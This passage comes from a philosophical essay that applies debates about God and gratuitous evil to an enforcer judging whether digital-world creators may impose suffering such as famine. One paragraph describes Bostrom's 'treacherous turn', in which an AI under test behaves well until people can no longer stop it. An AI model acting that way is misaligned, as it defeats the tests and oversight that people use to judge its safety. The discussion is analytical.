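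The community gave its inhabitants their lives and keeps them running, so it could claim at least a parent's rights over them. It would then also have to accept the limits on those rights. Tom's starvation breaks the first limit unless the rest of his existence makes up for it. It breaks the second limit even if his collapse did produce the relief effort, because a character who felt nothing could have collapsed in his place.

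### Using people as means

Many philosophers think that weighing benefits misses what is wrong with ruining Tom to benefit his neighbours. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means to an end. Ron (2025), in *How reincarnations can resolve moral issues for non-sufferer-focused theodicies*, takes this objection seriously, along with a related one about horrendous evils. Some philosophers hold that a good God would "defeat" such evils as well as outweigh them. Defeating an evil requires a benefit that goes mainly to the sufferer, significantly outweighs the suffering, and would not have come about without it. A pleasant afterlife may compensate Tom, but it doesn't defeat his starvation if he could have had that afterlife without starving.

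One reply is that making a world is very different from using the people in it. In *The Non-Consequentialist Argument from Evil*, Mooney imagines a button that starts a universe much like ours. Whoever presses it indirectly causes every later murder and disease, but doesn't murder or torture anyone. Similarly, someone who introduces two friends doesn't kill their future daughter, although she will eventually die. Ron doesn't dispute this, but points out that God also chooses what the button does. If God could have made almost the same world without one man's suffering, and included that suffering because it benefits another man, God used the first man as a means.

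That applies with more force to the community, which itself wrote the famine into its world. Mooney's view of *running* a world also counts against the community. Suppose you have to hold down a second button to keep the universe going, and you are standing near a child whose parents are torturing her. You could save her without letting go. Mooney thinks you should, even if her suffering would lead to some greater good. God may be exempt, on Mooney's account, because everything that exists depends on God so completely that the world belongs to God, but a community running a world on a computer has no such claim to it.

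### A policy that benefits everyone

Dustin Crummett offers a different answer in *Sufferer-Centered Requirements on Theodicy and All-Things-Considered Harms* (2017). As Ron explains it, a person may lose from one episode of suffering and still gain overall from God's general policy of allowing suffering, because they benefit from other people's suffering. If the policy is good for each person on the whole, God seems to wrong nobody by adopting it.

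In a hypothetical example, six inhabitants take turns going through a famine. The one who suffers loses 10 units, and each of the other five gains 3 units from helping her. After six turns, everyone has suffered once and helped five times, so everyone is 5 units ahead.

Real lives don't work out so evenly. Some people die as infants, and others suffer so terribly that no later opportunity makes up for it. Ron therefore adds reincarnation, in which people live many lives in worlds that contain suffering, and God ensures that everyone ends up with a fair share of both the suffering and the benefits that depend on it. The joys of an ordinary heaven can't make the *policy* of allowing suffering good for the victim, because they don't depend on anyone's having suffered.

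Ron considers an objection that compares God to a doctor who cures a patient's deadly disease and then steals his wallet. The patient is better off overall, but the doctor has still wronged him. Ron answers that a just God won't let anyone enjoy the benefits of other people's suffering without carrying part of the burden, so the suffering and the benefits form a "package deal". On this view, God is more like a doctor who charges a standard fee so that the hospital can keep treating people.

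Requiring someone to suffer as part of a package deal is fair when the suffering makes some good possible. Tom's starvation does so only if others gain from it something they couldn't have gained more gently, so the deal still depends on necessity. Otherwise, his suffering would only keep everyone's share equal. Ron accepts that God might bring someone back to life for one more episode of suffering if their share required it. A community that sent a recovered inhabitant back into a famine for that reason would alarm any enforcer.

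A policy can benefit everyone and still contain gratuitous suffering. Suppose that in a milder famine each victim loses 4 units and each helper gains 2. After six turns everyone is 6 units ahead, more than under the harsher policy. Crummett's argument may answer the complaint that the community used Tom, but the community would still have to explain why it didn't choose the milder famine.

### What later digital lives could supply

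A community could carry out something like Ron's scheme. It could give Tom further lives, decide what each would contain, and keep a record of what he had suffered and gained. The enforcer could check that record, though nobody can check one kept by God.

Evening things out would take much more suffering, however. In the example above, the first famine left one person badly off, and the policy became good for her only after four other people had gone through famines. The community would also have to last that long. If it ran out of money after four turns, the four people who had suffered would each be 1 unit behind, and the other two would each be 12 ahead.

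The later lives would also have to be Tom's. Believers in reincarnation can say that his soul passes into a new body, but the community has only his data. If it keeps his mind running after the famine, with his memories, the person who goes on is Tom if anyone is, but he may be too damaged to help anybody or build anything. If it restores a copy saved before the famine, the copy is healthy, but the Tom who starved stops existing and seems to get nothing from the copy's life. Even if the copy is Tom, as someone who thinks a person is simply a pattern of information might say, he could have had the same good life without the famine, so that life doesn't defeat the starvation.

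### Which goods to admit

The restriction that gives up the least is to exclude relief from a hardship that the creator introduced. It loses nothing of value, because the inhabitants would have had the same benefit if the hardship had never existed. It also stops creators from taking food away and then citing its return as a justification.

A stricter rule would also leave out every achievement or virtue that consists of responding to designed hardship. This would block yo-yo theology completely, but it would rule out the patience that people learn from mild hunger and probably any other challenge a creator might set. It seems better to count these goods but not let their value keep rising as the creator makes the hardship worse. However, this denies the plausible claim that people who end a terrible evil have achieved more than people who end a minor one. A community that prizes heroism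 will object, with some justification, that the enforcer is imposing its own values.

Benefits to other people need a separate restriction. Mawson, in *Theodical Individualism*, argues against the principle that God would let people suffer only if the suffering did them enough good to outweigh it. As a rule for creators, the principle would protect Tom, but it would also forbid the transplant between the twins, which most people would allow. A narrower rule would apply only to severe suffering. It would count benefits to others only if the sufferer had agreed, or if the suffering prevented something about as bad that the creator had not introduced. The twins' parents would satisfy this rule because they didn't cause the illness, but the community would not. Under this rule, some great goods would never come about, including a relief effort that only a real collapse could have inspired.

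Such a rule depends heavily on consent, which God cannot obtain from people who don't yet exist. Swinburne has argued that God may presume they would make the heroic choice, and Alvin Plantinga, another philosopher of religion, has defended a similar view. Simpson replies that a person has no reason to volunteer if anyone else could take their place. The community doesn't have to presume consent, because it could wake its inhabitants somewhere comfortable, tell them about the famine, and ask who was willing to go. But their answers would mean very little if the community had designed them to say yes.

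## Whether there is a least amount of suffering that will do

Design B caps the shortages, but people still go hungry, and it is fair to ask why they must go hungry for so long. The necessity condition seems to require a creator to allow only the least suffering that will produce the good. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argues that there may be no least amount. If he is right, even a perfectly good creator would have to allow some suffering that achieves nothing, and no creator could follow a rule against all gratuitous suffering.

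### A sentence one day shorter

Merricks (2007), in *Zero-horrors game*, sets out one of van Inwagen's examples, a prison sentence. A man has committed an assault, and imprisoning him for ten years would deter others from doing the same. Ten years less a day would deter them just as well, and each day in prison is bad for him. A principle much like Rowe's forbids us to allow pointless evils, so we should take a day off the sentence. But the same reasoning applies to each shorter sentence, until the man serves no time at all and nobody is afraid of prison. Van Inwagen concludes that the principle is false, since a judge has to stop somewhere even though a slightly shorter sentence would have worked.

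The argument has the same shape in the famine world. Suppose each shortage under design B lasts 30 days.

1. A 30-day shortage teaches the inhabitants courage and mutual care.
2. If a shortage of any length teaches this, a shortage one hour shorter teaches it equally well.
3. A creator may not include gratuitous suffering.
4. So the community must cut an hour from the 30 days, then an hour from what remains, and after 720 cuts there is no shortage.
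5. But a world with no shortages does not teach the lesson.

Van Inwagen would have us give up the third claim. The community could then choose 30 days, although an hour less would have done.

*Peter van Inwagen on Gratuitous Evil* (Kraay 2014) describes two more of van Inwagen's examples. God's plan might require an impressively tall prophet, or a country that is fertile throughout a certain century. No least height makes a prophet impressively tall, and no least number of raindrops makes a country fertile. Van Inwagen thinks suffering may work the same way. In his story, people have turned away from God and must learn what that separation means by living in a world of horrors. The plan does not depend on any particular murder or tumour, but preventing them all would ruin it, so God has to draw an arbitrary line between the horrors to prevent and those to allow.

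Merricks turns this reasoning against van Inwagen. If the plan doesn't need any particular horror, God can prevent one, then another, and so on until none is left. The famine argument has the same fault. If 30 days of shortage teach the lesson, and an hour less always teaches it equally well, then the lesson can be taught with no shortage at all. That contradicts the fifth claim whatever creators may do, so giving up the moral rule doesn't remove the contradiction. The claim that an hour never matters must be false.

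Almeida (2009), in *On Evil's Vague Necessity*, finds the same contradiction in van Inwagen's argument about God, then tries to repair the argument by making each cut smaller than the last. In a famine version of the repair, a shortage teaches the lesson if and only if it lasts more than ten days. The community could keep halving the excess, going from 30 days to 20, then 15, then 12.5, without ever reaching ten, so there is no least amount that will do. But after ten cuts the shortage is only about 28 minutes longer than ten days, so the community could excuse a few needless minutes and not the other 20 days.

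Some critics deny that anyone could keep making such cuts, because people can't feel very small differences in pain. Kraay reports Andrew Cullison's reply that God could have made us more sensitive, with no limit to how sensitive. No community could give people unlimited sensitivity. Its machines run in steps of some smallest length, so it can choose from only a finite number of possible shortages. If it is clear which shortages teach the lesson, one of them is the shortest.

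### Where enough begins

It may not be clear which amounts of hunger are enough to teach courage. Oliveira (2021), in *Vagueness and the Problem of Evil*, connects van Inwagen's reasoning with the sorites paradox, the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing grains one by one eventually leaves no heap. The word "heap" is vague, and "enough hunger to teach courage" may be vague in the same way.

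Suppose three days of shortage are plainly too few and 12 are plainly enough, but nobody can say what the minimum is. One response is that there is an exact minimum, but we can't discover it. Van Inwagen dismisses this as a departure from the "bright world of good sense". Almeida accepts that the minimum may be vague, but argues that this does not threaten the ban on pointless evil. Kraay adds that God has no reason to choose an unclear case. If God wanted a hairy prophet, God would not give him a number of hairs that left people unsure whether he was hairy.

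The community could likewise choose 12 days, or 13 to be safe. The choice would be slightly arbitrary, as it is when lawmakers set a speed limit, and an enforcer would have no good reason to object. But doubts about the lengths between three and 12 days don't help anyone defend 30. In another of van Inwagen's examples, which Almeida quotes, a $25.00 parking fine is not unjust merely because $24.99 would deter people equally well. That seems right, but a fine of $2,500 would be unjust if $25 were enough to deter people.

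The lesson probably comes in degrees. Suppose that, of the 100 people who go hungry, 58 grow if the hunger lasts 30 days, 57 if it lasts 12 and ten if it lasts three. Cutting an hour makes too small a difference for anyone to notice, but many such cuts add up. The enforcer can avoid this puzzle by comparing lengths that are far apart. Going from 12 days to 30 adds 1,800 days of hunger across the group and improves one more person, which is a poor exchange even though nobody can name the best length.

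Van Inwagen's argument at least shows how a creator who cares about suffering could still allow slightly too much of it. Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1999), in *Is Theism Compatible with Gratuitous Evil?*, admit that it seems absurd at first for God to permit gratuitous evil, since it is hard to see why God would allow a horror that God did not need. They quote Stephen Wykstra, a critic of Rowe who agrees with him on this point, as saying that a God who allowed such suffering would have to enjoy the sight of it or be indifferent to it. But a creator who cares about suffering could also allow it because every stopping point was a little arbitrary.

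In *God, Evil, and Suffering*, Daniel Howard-Snyder (1999) relies on van Inwagen for a limited defence of God. He denies that God must have a reason for permitting each particular horror, but accepts that God must have one for permitting "so much evil rather than a lot less". A father may have a reason to let his son sometimes treat his daughter badly without having a reason to let the boy do it all the time, or push her off a cliff. Howard-Snyder says that a world without genocide would contain a lot less evil, and he cannot see what good we would lose in it. He defends God only by doubting that we would recognise God's reason if there were one. A community that can hand over its designs cannot use this defence to justify 18 unexplained days of hunger.

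Rowe (2008), in *Peter Van Inwagen on the Problem of Evil*, objects that van Inwagen hasn't explained the fawn's suffering. Van Inwagen suggests that any world with complex animals must either contain about as much suffering as ours or be "massively irregular", with its natural laws constantly interrupted. Rowe answers that God could have let the fawn die on the first day without this irregularity. But van Inwagen already grants that God could have prevented any one such case, and says only that God could not have prevented them all. The objection therefore needs to be about the total amount of suffering. Rowe makes it in that form against Hick. Even if soul-making requires people to believe that some suffering is excessive, he thinks there is obviously far more than it would take to convince them.

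Kraay points out that complaints about quantity concede van Inwagen's main claim, that God might permit some gratuitous evil. He asks instead why God would ever settle for a merely good enough result. The philosopher Chris Tucker replies that God would still aim for the best, and would stop short only for a special reason, such as there being no least amount of suffering that will do. An ordinary creator often has a special reason too. Each trial of a slightly shorter shortage costs money and makes more people hungry. A community that stopped at 13 days because further trials would hurt more people than they spared has acted well, but van Inwagen's argument doesn't excuse one that stopped at 30 because nobody bothered to look.

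### Whether people would stop helping

William Hasker gives a different reason why a good God might allow gratuitous evil. In *The necessity of gratuitous evil*, Hasker (1992) argues that morality would be undermined if God necessarily prevented all such evil. He uses "gratuitous" in the sense that depends on what God knows beforehand.

Kraay (2016) lays out Hasker's argument in *God and Gratuitous Evil (Part II)*. If God prevented all gratuitous evil, we would find out, because God wants us to know what God is like, and hiding the policy would take what Hasker calls a "massive disinformation campaign". Once we knew, we would have less reason to avoid harming people, since we could be confident that any harm God let us do served some purpose. We would also have less reason to cure diseases or store grain, and so to develop the foresight, courage and compassion that such work takes. God wants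 people to take responsibility for one another, so God leaves some gratuitous evil in the world. Hick had a similar worry about compassion, but Hasker extends it to people who are deciding whether to do wrong.

Rowe and the Howard-Snyders, among others, object that evil with such an important purpose isn't gratuitous. Hasker answers with an analogy to applause, which would continue if any one person stopped clapping but not if everyone did.

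Rowe (1991), in *Ruminations about evil*, also gives a more practical reply. Rowe argues that if God were in this position, God should avoid making the policy so plain to us, because it would be better for us to lack decisive knowledge of God's presence and policy than for God to let "horrendous, gratuitous evils abound in the world". Rowe adds that many theists already expect God to reveal such things decisively only in the next life.

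Hasker could say that God cannot deceive anyone, or that the deception would be worse than the evils. The second answer is hard to accept when the evils are horrendous. Howard-Snyder imagines learning that God would never have allowed an all-out nuclear war, although we had always believed one was possible. He thinks we should be grateful rather than complain of being misled.

Rowe and several other critics also doubt that people would lose their motives. Many theists believe that God prevents all gratuitous evil and still believe they have a duty not to hurt anyone. Hasker replies that such people are few, and that a great many others become complacent when they think everything is for the best. In *Excessive Gratuitous Evil*, Kraay objects that Hasker offers no evidence for these numbers. Psychologists could look for some, but even if Hasker were right about believers, it would not follow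 that people become complacent under every kind of protection.

### Rescue and redesign

An enforcer could not easily follow Rowe's advice to keep quiet, because a welfare floor is a public rule, and inhabitants who learn that their world has a creator may also learn the rule. So it matters whether knowing they are protected would make them careless.

Suppose the enforcer delivered grain whenever someone's neighbours refused to share. A hoarder could then correctly tell herself that nobody would go hungry because of her. Hasker (2012), in *Human Freedom and the Problem of Evil*, objects to routine help of this kind. He says that God judges all the earth but does not rule on minor local offences. Members of a community are responsible for one another, he argues, and an outsider who takes over that responsibility may do the community more harm than good.

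If the enforcer instead corrects the design in advance, by making the community limit the blight to a third of each crop, a bad year does less damage, but each household may still depend on its neighbours to get through it. A woman who keeps her surplus leaves somebody hungry, because no delivery makes up for it. She has as much reason to share as she would if blights had always been that mild.

She would be wrong to infer from the enforcer's approval of the design that her neighbour's hunger must serve a purpose and that she ought not to help him. The enforcer approved rules for the blight, but did not decide whether this man should go without supper tonight. It approved those rules partly because it expected people to help one another in bad years. If they took its approval as a reason not to help, the design would no longer produce the good that justified it.

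Redesign also takes far fewer interventions. Hasker argues that God could cure most individual cases of cancer, but that curing all of them would take millions of miracles a year and make nature too irregular to understand. Kraay answers by drawing on Philo, a character in David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, who thinks that a few hidden adjustments, such as a fair wind for a fleet on a useful errand, would do a great deal of good. Kraay suggests that God could likewise give a few cancer researchers more insight or stamina at the right moments. A community that has not yet started its world can more simply change the number in the program that sets how far a blight may spread.

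Kraay mentions an argument by Luke Gelinas that people could be motivated to develop virtues such as courage and compassion by responding to human wrongdoing alone, without natural disasters. If so, the inhabitants of a digital world could learn a good deal from dealing with hoarders, even if the crops never failed. Hasker himself agrees with the theologian Austin Farrer that health and moderate plenty generally produce more good, even moral good, than any evil does.

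Redesign could still discourage people if the creator aimed at a fixed amount of hardship. Hasker imagines someone who could stop a pandemic but believes that God keeps the world's gratuitous evil within a certain range. She expects God to allow more evil elsewhere if she succeeds, so she wonders why she should bother. Kraay replies that people sensibly care about the difference they make nearby, and that her efforts might be what keeps the total within the range. But inhabitants would have good reason to give up if the creator really did send a new blight whenever they overcame the old one. A welfare floor should therefore set upper limits on hardship, and creators should not treat those limits as targets.

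### Rules and the harms they cause

The distinction between type and token also applies to the rules of a world, since a creator may need a policy without needing every harm that results from it. Stable laws, for example, let people make plans, but they also let a falling branch kill someone whose death does no good. A creator may likewise need chance without needing every harm it causes.

Suppose the community wants uncertain harvests, because people who always knew which years would be bad would have little use for foresight. It gives each year an independent one-in-ten chance of crop failure. Over a thousand years it should expect about 100 failures, and about one run of three in a row. The inhabitants' stores can last through only two bad years, so people starve in the third, even though the community didn't need that famine to make harvests uncertain.

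It did not need rules that allowed such a famine, either. It could have added a rule that a good harvest always follows two failures in a row. It should then expect about 99 failures in a thousand years, and no runs of three. The inhabitants might eventually notice the pattern and relax after a second bad year, but they would face almost as much uncertainty as before. Kraay reports the philosopher Michael Peterson's claim that removing the possibility of great evils removes the possibility of great goods in proportion, and points out that Peterson gives no argument for it. In the example, the extra rule prevents the starvation while preventing only about one crop failure in 100.

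The need for stable laws also has limits as a justification for suffering. Howard-Snyder imagines a squirrel that hits a branch as it falls from a tall fir deep in the mountains. Howard-Snyder rejects the argument that if God spared the squirrel its pain, fairness would require God to spare everyone in similar accidents, and the laws of nature would soon be useless to us. The reason given is that people's choices depend on what happens around them, not on what a squirrel feels where nobody can see it. The creator of a digital world could give animals in remote forests no feelings at all, as it can with human characters, without making anyone's plans less reliable.

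An enforcer could apply the test for gratuitous suffering to events or to designs. If it tests events, it asks of each past harm whether the creator could have prevented that one without losing anything important. In a world with chance in it, the answer is nearly always yes, because the community could have intervened just that once. But the same is true of every failed harvest, and intervening every time would eliminate chance. Hick defends God with a similar argument. If God removed the worst evils, he says, the next worst would seem exceptional, and God would have nowhere to stop short of paradise. Madden and Hare reply that God could calculate the effect of each removal and stop at the point where soul-making worked best.

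The enforcer tests a design by comparing whole sets of rules, much as Madden and Hare suggest. It asks whether the creator had good reason to expect that another available set would achieve about as much with less suffering. This standard is fairer for a creator that can't foresee what its rules will do to Tom in particular. If he starves under the best design the community could reasonably have found, he has had terrible luck, but the community did not wrong him by choosing it.

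The world's rules about rescue are also part of its design. The enforcer can compare a policy of never sending food with one of sending it to anyone who has gone a week without it. Hasker objects to routine help, but this help would come only in emergencies. Neighbours would still be responsible for preventing the first week of hunger, and if they failed, Tom would survive, perhaps unbroken.

Events still matter as evidence about the design. If the community predicted one famine in a thousand years and three happen in the first century, the prediction was probably wrong. If the community then changes nothing and a fourth famine happens, its excuse is much weaker than it may have been for the first.

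In some digital worlds it would be fair to apply the test to particular events. Computers usually produce "chance" by a fixed calculation from a starting number. If the rest of the program is equally predictable, and the community runs it again from the same starting number, the same crops fail and the same people starve. The community took a risk with Tom's life on the first run, but on the second it knows that he will starve, so it has to justify his starvation in particular.

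## How an enforcer could know that suffering was unnecessary

An enforcer that compares designs will sometimes find no good reason for a world's harshness, but it might have missed one. Rowe had the same difficulty with the fawn, because nobody can survey every possible good. Much of the debate over his argument concerns what people may conclude when they look for a justification and find none.

### Rowe's inference

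In later papers Rowe added a real case to the fawn's, that of a five-year-old girl whom a man raped, beat and strangled in Flint, Michigan, in 1986. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his reasoning as a step from one claim to another:

- P: No good we know of would justify an all-powerful, all-knowing being in permitting either of these cases.
- Q: So it is likely that no good at all would justify such a being in permitting them.

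Rowe counts a good as known if we can conceive of it and recognise it as good in itself, even if we have no idea whether it will ever exist. Endless happiness in heaven counts, although nobody has a clear picture of it. Rowe defends P by arguing that an all-powerful being could have had some of the known goods without permitting the murder, and that the others would not justify permitting it. Moving from P to Q is an ordinary inductive step, like concluding that a lake has no pike in it after fishing there for years, and Rowe accepts that it can go wrong.

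Stephen Wykstra objected in 1984 that, roughly, failing to find something justifies concluding that it doesn't exist only if it is reasonable to believe that we would probably have noticed it if it did. He called this CORNEA, the "Condition of Reasonable Epistemic Access", and later nicknamed the inferences it governs "noseeum" inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* gives the example of someone looking around a camp. Seeing no grizzly bear is good evidence that there isn't one, but seeing no small bugs is poor evidence that there are none, because bugs are easy to miss.

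Wykstra thinks God's reasons, like the bugs, would be hard for us to see even if they were there. He compares the gap between God's mind and ours to the gap between a parent's mind and a one-month-old baby's. Another philosopher, William Alston, argued that a beginner at chess who can't see why Garry Kasparov made a certain move should not conclude that Kasparov had no reason for it. Rowe replied that Kasparov has a good reason to hide his plan from his opponent, while God has a strong reason to explain, because people could bear their suffering better if they understood what it was for.

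Michael Bergmann, another skeptical theist, argues that we have no good reason to think the possible goods and evils we know of, or the connections we know of between them, are representative of all that there are, according to Danaher's summary in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. Suppose a woman draws a thousand marbles at random from a huge barrel and finds no red ones. Red marbles are probably rare in that barrel. But if she could reach only the top layer, and doesn't know how the barrel was filled, she can say very little about what lies underneath. Bergmann thinks we are in this second situation with respect to goods. The philosopher Erik Wielenberg describes this doubt as the core of skeptical theism.

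### Whether the same doubts would stop people helping

Suppose a nurse can end a patient's agony by turning a valve, and can think of no reason not to. If she turns it, she assumes that no hidden good depends on the agony, and her only evidence is that she can't think of one. Almeida and Oppy, in *Sceptical Theism and Evidential Arguments from Evil*, deny that human ignorance defeats Rowe's argument so easily. They argue that if skeptical theists' doubts are enough to undermine his inference, the same doubts undermine inferences like the nurse's, on which ordinary moral reasoning depends. Philosophers call this the moral paralysis objection, because someone who took the doubts seriously might never feel entitled to help anybody.

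According to Almeida and Oppy's *Reply to Bergmann and Rea*, Bergmann and Michael Rea answered in 2005 by denying that skeptical theism by itself undermines ordinary moral practice and by pointing to background beliefs that theists are likely to have. Many theists believe, for example, that God has told people to help one another. A nurse who believes this doesn't need to survey every possible good to have a reason to turn the valve. A skeptical theist can also say that people's moral duty is to act on the reasons they can see. The patient's agony might serve some unknown good or lead to some unknown evil, and the nurse has no reason to expect one more than the other.

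This reply works less well for someone who believes that a perfectly good being is watching. *Luke Tucker's New Defense of the Moral Paralysis Objection to Skeptical Theism* (exapologist, 2023) quotes the abstract of a paper by Tucker, who holds that skeptical theists ought to accept what he calls the "God-Knows-Best Argument" whenever they could prevent some apparently pointless evil. That argument always concludes that they should not intervene. Presumably this is because God can see the patient too, knows far more than the nurse, and has so far let the agony go on. A theist might answer that God is letting it go on partly so that the nurse can be the one to stop it.

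An enforcer doesn't have this problem, because nobody thinks a perfectly good being designed the famine world. The enforcer can also use the skeptical theists' answer. If the nurse may act on the reasons she can see, without being certain that the agony is pointless, an enforcer may ban a famine on the same basis.

### Questioning a creator

By Wykstra's condition, the enforcer's failure to find a reason counts against a creator if the enforcer would probably have found one if there were one. It usually would, because a community that designed a famine for a purpose knows what the purpose was and can explain it. A good that the community never thought of can't excuse its decision, so Bergmann's doubts about unknown goods do little to help human creators. A creator with superhuman intelligence might aim at goods that people can't understand, but it could still try to explain them to an enforcer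 at least as intelligent.

The community also has a strong motive to explain itself, because it wants permission to run its world. If it offers no reason for the suffering, it probably doesn't have a good one. But it may also make up a reason, so the best evidence is what it wrote before the launch, including its forecasts, the designs it rejected and its members' arguments about them. If the early records discuss how exciting a famine would be for visitors, and nobody mentions courage until the enforcer makes contact, the enforcer should not believe that the famine was meant to benefit the inhabitants.

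A creator could go further in deceiving inspectors by showing them a gentle copy of its world while the real one ran elsewhere. Danaher compares skeptical theism with Nick Bostrom's worry about a similar deception in tests of advanced AI. People might keep an AI in a simulated environment and release it once it had behaved well through many trials. Bostrom replies that an intelligent system could realise what the trials were for and behave well until people could no longer stop it, which he calls a "treacherous turn". Danaher points out that Bostrom and the skeptical theists both block an inference from how things seem to how they are. To guard against a staged copy, the enforcer would have to examine the program that is actually running, at times the community didn't choose, and account for all the hardware. That would be a great deal of work, but no comparable inspection is possible with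 God.

A community might say that it has a reason but can't put it into words. Wielenberg has discussed a similar problem about God, namely whether a skeptical theist can trust divine testimony. If some unknown good could justify God in permitting a murder, perhaps another could justify God in deceiving us. In the same way, if unknown goods can excuse starving Tom, they can presumably excuse lying to an enforcer about it. The more the community relies on unknown goods, the less reason an enforcer has to believe what it says.

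Creators make noseeum inferences too. When the community says that nothing gentler would have worked, it usually means that it looked for something gentler and didn't find it. How good this evidence is depends on how thoroughly it searched. If its designers spent an afternoon searching, they could easily have missed design B. If they tried hundreds of variations, and nobody won the prize they offered rival communities for a gentler version, one may well not exist.

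### Easy fixes left undone

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, asks what we could infer about our creators if our world were digital. Our world contains a great deal of suffering that looks unnecessary, from tooth decay to the Holocaust, so the creators either can't prevent it or prefer not to. If they can't, Schwitzgebel finds them pitiful. He says a world with billions of suffering people in it "needs a good user interface", yet these creators couldn't even have given Hitler a heart attack, which nobody would have taken for a miracle.

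Schwitzgebel thinks the other possibility is more likely, because anyone with the power to build a world probably has the power to adjust it. The creators might be scientists who see us as laboratory animals, or artists whose audience admires the cruelty. He also considers some traditional defences of God. Leibniz held that any change would have made things worse. Eleonore Stump argues that God lets people suffer only what gives them their best chance to flourish, which would mean that every child who starves to death had no better chance. Schwitzgebel allows that such views might be true, but he doubts that anyone would reach them by looking at the world without first assuming that its creator was good. Even a casual look turns up fixes that should be easy for such powerful creators, and he takes the absence of these fixes as a sign that the creators are cruel or "at best grossly irresponsible".

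A community that can build a digital world may not be able to adjust every part of it. If it formed its inhabitants' minds by training them, for example, it may not know how to make them less prone to despair. It has much less excuse for suffering caused by the weather, which it could change by editing a few numbers in its program. And if it knew before the launch that it couldn't intervene, launching the world was reckless.

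An enforcer can also judge an easy fix more easily than a whole world. Suppose the inhabitants of the famine world get toothache, and the enforcer imagines a second world that is the same except that teeth don't rot. The second world probably contains nearly all the unknown goods of the first. To defend allowing toothache, the community would have to claim that some unknown good depends on it.

The enforcer should still ask why nobody made the fix. Perhaps the teeth came from a standard library of bodies that many communities use, and nobody checked them. The community would then have been careless but not cruel. Or perhaps the fix has a drawback that only the designers know about. Inhabitants who never had toothache might ignore infections that spread to the jaw. If so, the designers can point to the part of the program that makes the infections spread, and the enforcer can look for a milder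 warning sign than toothache.

### What greater intelligence would not settle

A very intelligent enforcer would notice gentler designs that people miss. *Artificial intelligence and the alienness of God* (2025) rejects the hope that, in our own world, such intelligence could overcome the human limitations that skeptical theists rely on. It argues that any AI able to work out whether evil is gratuitous would probably be as opaque to us as the causal structure of the world God made, so we would have two alien intelligences to understand. The paper also argues that evils can be defeated only if we have a relational understanding of why God permitted them, and that neither we nor our post-human descendants seem able to have this with an inscrutable God.

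An enforcer's opacity matters more when it judges suffering necessary than when it judges it unnecessary. If the enforcer says that a famine was unnecessary, it can produce a gentler design. People can examine that design without knowing how the enforcer came up with it, though they may still have to trust its forecast of how the inhabitants would respond. A verdict that the famine was necessary is a claim that no other attainable design would have done as well, and people may have only the enforcer's word for that.

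The paper's other argument concerns Tom more than the enforcer. A certificate that his starvation had been necessary would probably not reconcile him to it. He might want to hear from the people who chose it, who, unlike an inscrutable God, can come and talk to him. But the enforcer can decide whether to allow a famine without reconciling anyone to it.

An enforcer could find out whether a gentler design works by running both designs and comparing them, but if the inhabitants are conscious, people would suffer in the trial too. The smaller the difference between the designs, the more people the trial needs. Suppose design A starves 100 people and breaks 40 of them, while design B leaves 100 people hungry and breaks 5. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, which are common standards in medical trials, the enforcer would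 need about two dozen people under each design. About ten of those who starved would break.

Detecting a smaller difference requires far more people. If a 30-day shortage improves 58 people in 100 and a 12-day shortage improves 57, a trial meeting the same standards would need about 38,000 people for each length. About 76,000 people would go hungry to answer a question about a world in which 100 people do. That could make sense only if enforcers would apply the answer to a great many other worlds.

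The enforcer can gather evidence more gently by studying worlds that have already run and by stopping a trial as soon as people start to break down. It could also fill the trial with characters that feel nothing, provided they behave as people would. It would then learn who shared grain and who gave up, but not how much the hunger would hurt a real person.

An enforcer could also try to predict what will happen without running anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish. That limit doesn't apply to a world on a finite machine, but there may still be no quicker way to learn what such a world will do than to carry out its steps. A prediction detailed enough to follow Tom's thoughts through a famine might amount to running Tom, in which case the enforcer would have starved him by making the prediction.

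Rougher predictions carry less risk of this, and they are often good enough. A casino's owners can't predict a single spin of the wheel, but they know they will make money over the year. An enforcer can likewise know that a blight with no upper limit will starve somebody sooner or later.

Even perfect predictions would not establish how much courage is worth. Two enforcers could agree that design A improves two more people than design B and breaks 35 more, and one might still prefer A. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. Danaher has some sympathy for the opposite view, that more intelligent minds are more likely to discover objective moral truths, if there are any, and to act on them. If that view is right, a very intelligent enforcer might be a good judge of what courage is worth. But the people who appoint it would have to settle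 this dispute before relying on its intelligence alone, and an enforcer with terrible values could still forecast accurately.

### How sure the enforcer has to be

The enforcer will rarely be certain that suffering is necessary, so it needs to know how confident it must be before it permits a designed hardship. It can make two mistakes. If it bans a world whose suffering was necessary, everyone loses *B*, the good that the world would have contained minus the suffering. If it permits a world whose suffering was unnecessary, it allows an avoidable harm, *H*. Let *p* be the probability that the suffering is necessary.

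A ban is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected loss is *pB*. Permission is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*H*. Permitting the world is better when

(1 − *p*)*H* < *pB*

Adding *pH* to both sides gives *H* < *p*(*H* + *B*), so the enforcer should permit the world only when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

Suppose wrongly permitting a world causes a loss of 80 units and wrongly banning one causes a loss of 20. The enforcer should then permit a world only if it thinks the suffering there is more than 80 percent likely to be necessary. At 70 percent, a ban has an expected loss of 14 and permission one of 24, so the enforcer should ban the world. At 90 percent, the expected losses are 18 and 8, so it should permit the world.

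| Harm of a wrong permission (*H*) | Net good lost by a wrong ban (*B*) | Probability of necessity required |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 990 | 10 | 0.99 |

So the rule is lenient towards mild hardship in a good world. With the figures in the first row, the enforcer should permit hardship that is probably unnecessary, as long as there is more than a one-in-five chance that it is necessary. The rule is very strict when the possible harm is severe and the good at stake is modest.

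The quality of the community's search for alternatives affects *p*. Suppose the enforcer initially thinks a gentler design is as likely to exist as not, and the community has searched without finding one. If the search would have found an existing design 90 percent of the time, the probability that there is none rises to about 0.91, which is enough for a threshold of 0.8. If the search would have found one only 20 percent of the time, the probability rises to about 0.56. Reaching 0.8 would require a success rate of 75 percent. The enforcer could estimate the success rate by giving the community's designers practice problems whose gentler solutions it already knows. Committees that review animal experiments also have to judge whether researchers have looked hard enough for alternatives.

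Merely mentioning unknown goods should not raise *p*, because the hardship may also do unknown harm, and the community has given no reason to think the goods are more likely.

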